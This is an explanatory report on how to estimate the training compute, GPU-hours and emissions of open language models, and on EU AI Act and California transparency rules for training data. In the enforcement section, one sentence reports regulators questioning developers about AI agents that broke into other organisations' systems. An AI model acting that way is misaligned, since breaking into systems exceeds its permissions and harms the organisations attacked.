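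The 3,600 converts hours into seconds, and peak speed is the most FLOP a chip can do per second. Chips never sustain that speed for a whole run, because they have to wait for data and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%.

The hardware method counts everything that ran on the chips, however unusual the training technique, but it can't show how much compute each technique used. The parameter method can show this if the developer discloses the number of tokens for each stage. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses.

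Developers often leave out utilisation, but readers can estimate it by dividing the compute estimated from parameters and training tokens by the compute the chips would have delivered at full speed over the reported hours. A result above 100% would mean at least one published figure is wrong. A very low result suggests the chips ran inefficiently or the hours include other work.

### Llama 3.1

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and every parameter is active for every token. The parameter method gives:

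6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have delivered:

30.84 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 1.11 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The implied utilisation is about 34%, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% when training on very long texts. At 41%, the hardware method gives 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20% more than the parameter method.

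Part of the gap arises because the parameter formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which raises the implied utilisation to about 37%.

At 41% utilisation, that detailed count would take 27.5 million GPU-hours, which leaves another 3.3 million hours unexplained. Hardware failures account for little of this. GPUs failed about every three hours during the run, but Erben and colleagues estimate that this lowered utilisation by about 1%. The rest may be post-training, since the model card defines training time as the total GPU time required to train each model.

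Meta's stated budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP exactly matches the estimate from the parameter method, but the match is weaker confirmation than it appears because Meta may have counted operations slightly differently. Meta also reports that a budget of that size would suit a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, which would need 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the parameter method.

The gap is much larger for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. The table uses an assumed figure of about 15 trillion training tokens for each.

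| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Compute by the parameter method (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 34% |

The same company trained all three models on the same type of chip, so the low figures for the smaller ones are surprising. Attention makes up a larger share of the computation in a small model, but the difference is too small to explain a fall to 14%. The hours may include more than one run or a lot of post-training. Assuming 40% utilisation for the 8B model would overestimate its training compute almost threefold.

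### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. The parameter method gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware method is harder to apply because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format that is less precise than 16-bit formats but faster to process. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the H100's peak as 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit format and twice that in 8-bit. The H800 has the same peak speeds but slower connections between chips.

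DeepSeek's utilisation was about 34% measured against the 16-bit peak, almost the same as for Llama 3.1 405B, and 17% against the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek kept some operations in formats more precise than 8-bit, so the best figure is between the two.

DeepSeek-V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 671 billion parameters in total. A reader who used the total instead of the active parameters would make a much larger error than one who chose the wrong number format:

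| Inputs for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Tokens and 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens and all 671 billion parameters (wrong) | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours, 16-bit peak speed, 40% utilisation | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours, 8-bit peak speed, 40% utilisation | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |

Some chips can also skip half the parameters in each small block if the developer has set them to zero, and manufacturers sometimes quote a peak speed that assumes this. A reader who used that speed for a model trained without the shortcut would double the compute estimate.

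The parameter method counts operations regardless of their number format. Erben and colleagues say this matters little for judging a model, since models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit formats. They suggest an exception for experimental models with 1-bit parameters, for which the 6 in the formula might fall to about 0.16. But they calculated that number from energy use, so the result would no longer be a count of operations.

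DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible for a model of this size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million for all of training, about 12% more.

### Trinity Large

Trinity Large shows how far apart the two methods can be for a recent model. It has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 17 trillion tokens:

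6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Running 2,048 chips for 33 days uses about 1.62 million GPU-hours. The B300's peak speed in 16-bit format is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would have delivered 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The implied utilisation is only about 10%, half the low end of the usual range. Including the compute used for attention would raise it to 12% at most, by a rough count from the model's published dimensions.

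Sirovatka and colleagues describe several problems that would have slowed the chips. The B300 was new, some of the chips developed faults, and one version of the training software ran more slowly on them. The team also started with an 8-bit format but switched to 16-bit when training became unstable. The model's sparse design probably contributed too. Only about 3% of its parameters are active for each token, so the chips do relatively little arithmetic for the data they move.

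It is also unclear whether the 33 days include the team's first few runs, which failed. If they do, the chips spent some of that time on work that the parameter method doesn't count.

A reader without the token count would probably have assumed about 40% utilisation and estimated 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the parameter estimate. The parameter method is therefore safer for very sparse models on new chips.

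### Compute that the figures leave out

Both methods normally cover only the training that produced the released model. Developers also use compute for failed runs, experiments and synthetic data, and they rarely say how much.

In Trinity Large's failed runs, the model sent more and more tokens to a few of its sub-networks and stopped improving. The team made six changes at once to fix this. Sirovatka and colleagues explain the changes in detail but don't say how many GPU-hours the failed runs took.

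Small experiments may add little to the total. Meta trained a series of small models to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP for each. Even 100 of the largest would add less than 3% to the compute for the final model. Failed full-size runs could add much more.

Synthetic data can be a larger omission. A model that writes text uses about two operations per active parameter for each token, because it isn't learning at the same time:

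compute to generate text = 2 × active parameters of the generating model × tokens generated

DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens while preparing the data for Trinity Large. If the generating model had 8 billion active parameters, this took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 10% of the compute for Trinity Large's own pretraining. With 30 billion active parameters, the share would be 36%. Both estimates would be higher if they included the compute needed to process the pages being rewritten. DatologyAI used its own computing systems, so Arcee's GPU-hours would not include any of this work.

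In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. The compute therefore depends on how many answers the model wrote, a number developers seldom publish.

According to its model card, Trinity Large used 20 billion tokens for instruction tuning, about 0.1% of the pretraining total. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for V3, compared with 2.664 million for pretraining. But V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours are very unlikely to include the time spent training that model. Post-training probably took a larger share of the compute for V4 because of its specialist models.

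### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek's statement about the cost of V3 became famous, and people often misread it. The calculation itself is simple:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is not a record of what DeepSeek spent. According to the report, the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The calculation also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying data.

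Many writers nevertheless treated $5.576 million as the cost of developing the model. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) calls DeepSeek cost-efficient because it cost about $5–6 million, compared with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same work, and the paper doesn't show that they do. DeepSeek may well have trained V3 cheaply, but its GPU-hours are better evidence of that than the dollar total.

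Attempts to correct mistakes about the figure have also gone wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of AI-written research reports, describes an AI model checking a claim that V3 took "2,788M" GPU-hours. The checker correctly noted that this was a thousand times too high. But it also called the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that was missing from DeepSeek's paper, which in fact gives it in a table. A human reviewer marked the original claim as right, but the study's final verdict matched the checker's because of the thousandfold error.

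The same confusion has begun with Trinity Large. According to Lockwood's notes on Arcee's announcement, the company spent $20 million on four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage. But VentureBeat wrote that Arcee trained Trinity Large "for approximately $20 million over just 33 days".

Dividing $20 million by the 1.62 million GPU-hours of that run gives about $12 per GPU-hour, six times the price DeepSeek assumed. B300s cost more to rent than H800s, but most of the difference probably comes from what each total includes. Multiplying each model's GPU-hours by a suitable rental price would give a better comparison of the two models' costs.

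### Chinese developers and export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers under an early version of the rules, which the US government tightened in October 2023. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B300, need an export licence. A Chinese developer that names its hardware may therefore be giving evidence to US investigators.

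DeepSeek named the H800 in its report on V3. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, but only as the hardware the team used to test software that speeds up the model. Readers could easily mistake this for a statement about training hardware.

Hugging Face staff looked for hardware information on the site's 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* identifies Zhipu as the only notable developer whose training documents mention Ascend chips. It notes that news reports have often linked DeepSeek's training to Ascend, but that DeepSeek's own documents don't confirm the link.

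The strongest technical evidence points to Nvidia. In a November 2026 report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Unemployment Labs infers the hardware from the published weights. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of those numbers remain in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting settings and chip layouts for patterns that matched the traces.

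| Developer | Model matching Nvidia's older Hopper chips | Newer model matching Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4 Flash and V4 Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The evidence for the match is very strong. The method correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had named it, and the investigators reproduced the patterns for V4 Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips. But the fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers, and a developer could in principle have trained the model on different chips. The method also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, and a Chinese company may use chips in a data centre abroad.

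Some Chinese developers appear not to have moved to Blackwell. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent match Hopper chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops models, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular purpose, so the chips were probably not Nvidia GPUs, but the term doesn't identify their maker. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model's weights.

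DeepSeek and Moonshot named their chips when they used H800s, but the report lists no such statement for the newer models that match Blackwell. Export controls may discourage disclosure, but they can't be the whole explanation, because many developers outside China don't name their chips either. Companies may also withhold the information because of competition, or to avoid offending the Chinese government, which wants them to buy Chinese chips.

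More Chinese developers may soon train on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He expected Huawei to begin deliveries as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper, which reported from industry sources that DeepSeek will train its next main model on Huawei's chips.

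The Shenzhen government says a Huawei-led team used about 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining, which takes far more compute.

Silence about hardware means that readers can't cross-check the compute. For V4 Pro, the parameter method gives:

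6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek publishes no GPU-hours to compare with this. Unemployment Labs worked backwards from the same formula and estimated that DeepSeek needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a possible range of 750 to 6,000. For V3, the same approach gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek reported.

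But the estimate for V4 Pro assumes 35% utilisation. If DeepSeek had managed only 10%, as Arcee apparently did on its Blackwell chips, it would have needed at least 7,000. DeepSeek has more experience with large training runs, so it probably did better than that, but the true number could still be far from the central estimate.

### Energy and carbon

Accelerator-hours are also the starting point for estimates of energy use and emissions:

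energy = accelerator-hours × power per chip × data-centre overhead

carbon emissions = energy × grid intensity

Overhead covers cooling and other losses, so a factor of 1.1 means the data centre uses 10% more electricity than the computing equipment alone. Grid intensity is the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

Meta's model card gives 700 watts per chip for Llama 3.1. Without overhead, the 405B model used:

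30.84 million hours × 0.7 kilowatts = 21.6 million kilowatt-hours

The card lists emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which implies a grid intensity of about 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Meta says it adjusted the power figure for the data centre's efficiency, but that figure, 700 watts, is just the H100's maximum rated power. The card doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Meta applied an overhead at a later step. If it applied one of 1.1, the grid intensity would be 0.38. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user called mrchrisadams asked Meta how it had reached its emissions figures, in a question titled *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*.

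The card also reports zero emissions for the same electricity. The 8,930 tonnes is a location-based figure, calculated from the average emissions intensity of the local grid. The zero is a market-based figure, which reflects the energy a company has paid for. Meta buys enough renewable energy to match all its electricity use, as NVIDIA's copy of the card explains. The location-based figure is more useful for estimating the physical effect of training, because buying renewable energy elsewhere doesn't change which power stations supply the data centre.

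Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million GPU-hours and emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*. Emissions were 82% lower than the 11,390 tonnes for the three Llama 3.1 models together, almost entirely because of an 81% fall in GPU-hours rather than cleaner electricity.

A fixed 700 watts per chip gives only a rough estimate of the power used in training, because chips draw less while they wait. Willison quotes Meta describing sudden swings of tens of megawatts when thousands of GPUs pause or restart together. At full rated power, 16,384 H100s would draw only about 11.5 megawatts, so either other equipment caused much of the swing or Meta was describing a larger cluster.

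The GPU figure also omits other hardware. Each of Meta's servers has two ordinary processors beside its eight GPUs, and the training cluster used a storage system with 7,500 servers. The formula doesn't cover emissions from manufacturing all this equipment either.

For models without a published emissions figure, the biggest uncertainty may be where they were trained. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU hours come to about 1.95 million kilowatt-hours at 700 watts per chip. That would cause about 780 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, and 1,170 tonnes at 0.6. A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the cluster's location and the data centre's measured electricity use during training.

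## What the law requires developers to document, and who may read it

The European Union's AI Act requires many developers to record most of the figures discussed so far, including token counts, compute and energy use. Developers give these figures to regulators only on request and in confidence. The public gets only a summary of the training data, with hardly any numbers in it. Many open-source developers don't have to keep the confidential record.

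### The confidential form

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which usually means those that generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must keep technical documentation on the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

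The *Model Documentation Form* is a standard way to do this. It belongs to a voluntary code of practice, so developers can use another format if it covers what the Act requires. Each item on the form has boxes showing which of three groups may receive it:

- The AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, gets the most precise figures.
- National authorities, which supervise products that use the models, get rougher figures and have to ask through the AI Office.
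- Downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model, receive their part without asking, but it contains nothing about the compute, chips or energy used in training.

The AI Office does not automatically receive completed forms. It must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive.

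### The public summary

Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. For the total amount of text, a developer ticks one of three boxes. The bottom box is for totals under 1 billion tokens, the top one is for totals above 10 trillion, and the middle one covers everything in between. The developer can instead give an approximate size in another unit.

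Almost every large open model belongs in the top box, from Motif 3 (12.5 trillion tokens) to Qwen3 (36 trillion). A.X K2, with 8.2 trillion, is in the middle box, as a model trained on only 2 billion would be. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compared the summaries of 11 models. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, was in the same box as Google's much more powerful Gemini 3 Pro.

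For languages, developers write a description that focuses on the EU's official languages. They don't have to give shares, so a developer could list Irish without revealing that it made up 0.01% of the text. The rules on data sources are more detailed:

| Type of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset, meaning one with more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (such as text), and a general description of the rest |
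| Commercially licensed data | Whether the developer used any, and of what kind, but no names |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data the developer scraped | The crawlers' names, the dates, the types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its products |
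| Synthetic data | The names of any generating models on the market, and information about any others |

Small companies need to list only the top 5% of scraped domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000 of them, while a small one would list 1,000. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The template also doesn't define the "size" of scraped content, and ranking domains by tokens could give a different list than ranking them by bytes.

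The domain list applies only to pages the developer scraped or had someone else scrape. Common Crawl snapshots count as public datasets, so a developer who downloads one has to name the snapshot but not the websites in it. If one developer scrapes a set of pages and another gets the same pages from a snapshot, only the first has to list the sites.

The Commission says that developers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". It presents this as a balance between trade secrets and the interests of people who need the information to enforce their rights.

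### Llama 3.1 405B in both documents

The form and the template both use Llama 3.1 405B as an example of a model name. Meta released the model in 2024 and has until August 2027 to comply, but the figures it has already published show what each group of readers would learn.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.05 × 10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion | Nothing |
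| Training tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | Nothing | More than 10 trillion |
| Language mix | General description | General description | Nothing | General description |
| Data sources | Types of source and how Meta obtained the data | Same as the AI Office | Types of source | Large public datasets, top scraped domains, other sources in general terms |
| Chip time | 1 × 10⁶ H100 days | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
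| Length of training | Days, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing | Nothing |
| Energy | 2.2 × 10⁴ MWh | 2.2 × 10⁴ MWh | Nothing | Nothing |

The energy figure assumes 700 watts per chip and no data-centre overhead.

Developers may round hardware days to one significant figure, so the AI Office could learn less about chip time than anyone can already read in Meta's model card. Rounding turns 1.285 million H100 days into 1 million, an error of 22%. Developers must give token counts to two significant figures, but the form doesn't specify whether to count repeated text. The training data for the first phase of Soofi S could therefore be reported as 16, 20 or 23 trillion tokens, a much larger difference than rounding the token count could cause.

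National authorities get compute only to the nearest order of magnitude, but they get energy as precisely as the AI Office does. This partly defeats the purpose of the rounding, because they can estimate compute from energy. At 700 watts per chip, 22,000 megawatt-hours is about 31 million chip-hours. If the chips are H100s at 40% utilisation, that implies 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within 20% of Meta's own figure. The authority would have to guess the type of chip, because hardware days go only to the AI Office.

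The public summary would contain far less about tokens and compute than Meta has already published, but probably more about sources. Meta divided Llama 3.1's data into four categories without naming any datasets. The template would require Meta to name the large public datasets and many of the sites it scraped.

Under the 3% rule, developers may not have to name their most controversial datasets. The first Llama's seven sources contained about 1,263 billion tokens, so if all of them count as public datasets, the cut-off would be about 38 billion. Only Common Crawl, C4 and the GitHub code exceed it. The two book collections had about 28 billion tokens between them, so Meta would not have had to name Books3, the dataset cited in the authors' lawsuit, and could have described its smaller datasets in general terms.

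### What the open-source exemption removes

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from three duties and keep two others:

| Duty | Does it apply to an exempt open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to downstream developers | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
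| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish the training-data summary | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must let people use, modify and distribute the model without charging for it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over that amount, and its restrictive licence would probably disqualify it anyway.

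The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models already provide. This is reasonable for a fully open model such as Olmo 3, whose data and training logs anyone can inspect. It is much less convincing for a model that is only open-weight, because the exemption doesn't require the developer to publish its training data or code. For such a model, the public summary may be the only account of training that EU law requires, and it has no field for compute.

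The exemption also relies on developers to calculate their own compute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold, but the developer of an exempt model below the threshold doesn't have to keep a record of the calculation for the authorities.

Companies that adapt someone else's model usually have no duties as developers of a general-purpose model. They take on these duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they have to document only what they added. A reader who wants an adapted model's full history therefore also needs the original developer's summary.

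### Who has published a summary

There is no official register of summaries, so researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, at Trinity College Dublin, search for them. They had found 39 by 7 August 2026 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, their *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, along with 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which they had found none. They grade each summary on transparency (whether it is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can act on it).

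| Open-weight model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, Poland | B+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
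| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |
| Granite 4.2 | IBM | None found | None found |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | None found | None found |

IBM's absence is surprising, since it scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 Transparency Index. It may have published summaries where the researchers didn't look, because developers often put them in obscure places. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models appear in neither list.

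The gap for GPT-OSS also affects other models. A developer that generates training text with a model on the market must name that model and link to its summary, if there is one. The K2 Horizon team used GPT-OSS-120B to write much of its synthetic data, so a reader trying to trace that text back would currently find no summary for GPT-OSS-120B.

The grading method comes from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They broke the template into 242 checks, such as whether a developer had given both a name and a contact address. They scored each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. When they searched in January 2026, they found only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

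Blankvoort and colleagues considered the Apertus summary the best example for others to follow. It covers four versions of the model in one document, and the developers filled in every field, including those that didn't apply.

SpeakLeash's summary describes Bielik as a fine-tuned Mistral model. The added data comes from Polish and EU legal and administrative texts, and from Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken in Poland. The summary is unusually helpful on languages, although it gives no amounts. It lost points because the list of public datasets was in separate papers.

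Microsoft's document for Phi-4 was the weakest. Microsoft should have stated whether it had used public data, but instead wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Yet its technical report on the same model gives the shares of synthetic data and rewritten web pages, which few developers disclose. A bad grade therefore applies only to the summary, and the developer may have disclosed more elsewhere.

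A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers counted optional fields as if they were compulsory. A developer who answers "no" to most questions can easily score well because it has little to explain, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the answers. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so there is no measure of how often two independent graders would agree.

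The problems the AI Accountability Lab reported in August are easier to verify than the grades. None of the developers listed the websites they scraped. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages were included. Some used phrases such as "may use", which left it unclear whether they had filtered out illegal content for a particular model.

At that time, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance now have one too, and the total has doubled. Enforcement probably contributed, though the researchers may also have become better at finding the documents.

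### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Its first formal requests for information followed within weeks, and accounts of them differ. The most direct account, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology. It reports that the AI Office asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing, and separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies contacted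 included some that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

The other accounts mostly fit this one:

- Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. He represents AI developers and adds that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions.
- Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, mentions only questions about security, reportedly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This appears to be the first set.
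- Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, and TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September. Both are dates on which the Commission reportedly confirmed the requests, not when it sent them.

Only the copyright requests concern the training-data summaries. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell which open-weight developers were among them. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. None of these accounts reports a fine.

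In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concerned AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, so they are not evidence of action on training data.

Even full enforcement would not verify every detail of a summary. The AI Office can check whether a developer completed the template correctly, but the European Commission says it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

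Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to many of the best-known open-weight models, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and the original Kimi K2. If a developer no longer has some of the information, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, it may explain the gap instead.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories of information. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), these include the types of data, how the developer obtained and cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. The law is about data, so it doesn't require developers to disclose compute.

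Developers' first disclosures have been very general. OpenAI lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The same list would fit many large models and doesn't tell authors whether OpenAI used their work. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok model was trained on a particular drawing. The summary might name a dataset and say when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

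xAI is challenging the law in court. It argues that the law makes it give up trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

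### How much should be public

Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work, because without evidence they may not be able to bring a case. A Hungarian publisher faced this problem in a dispute with Google at the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that two questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The opinion isn't binding, but it shows how secrecy about training data can protect a developer before a court decides whether the training was lawful.

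The current summary would help such a publisher only if its site were among the listed domains. For other sites, the Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain, but developers may refuse. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission from the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, asks the Commission to develop ways to put the transparency duty into practice. It also proposes an EU register of rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining.

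Developers reply that details of their data are trade secrets. This is a stronger argument against publishing the exact mixture than against publishing a token count, which most open developers already disclose. The EU's three ranges therefore protect a figure that few open developers treat as secret. As for the effort, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small open-source teams can produce a good summary, large companies can too.

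Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing broad ranges over the precise figures on size and composition that Open Future had proposed. Orr doubts that more detail about contents would be enough. Knowing what a dataset includes doesn't explain why the developer chose it, how its crawlers decided which pages to collect, or how anyone could contest those choices. This is a good reason to ask for explanations as well, but people can hardly question a developer's choice of data without knowing what it chose.

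A reasonable compromise would be to publish the figures the form already provides for national authorities: tokens to one significant figure, compute to the nearest power of ten, and energy use. Developers who consider their compute secret could round the energy figure too, since others can use it to estimate compute fairly closely. One significant figure is enough to distinguish a model trained on 12 trillion tokens from one trained on 30 trillion, which the summary's ranges cannot do. To cover open-weight models, the EU would have to narrow the open-source exemption or add the figures to the public summary, which exempt developers must publish anyway.

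Rightsholders would gain little from better totals. It would help them more if developers had to answer questions about particular domains, which developers could do without publishing their full mixture.

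## Whether published figures can place a model above or below a compute threshold

Published figures clearly place most well-documented open models above or below the legal compute thresholds. Models within about a factor of two of a threshold are harder to place. The closest is DeepSeek-V4 Pro. By the parameter method, its pretraining compute is 3% below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. DeepSeek hasn't published enough about the rest of the model's training to show whether the total exceeds that level.

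### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Threshold | Where it applies | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | The Commission normally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose, so the developer has the basic duties on documentation and copyright |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | The AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks |
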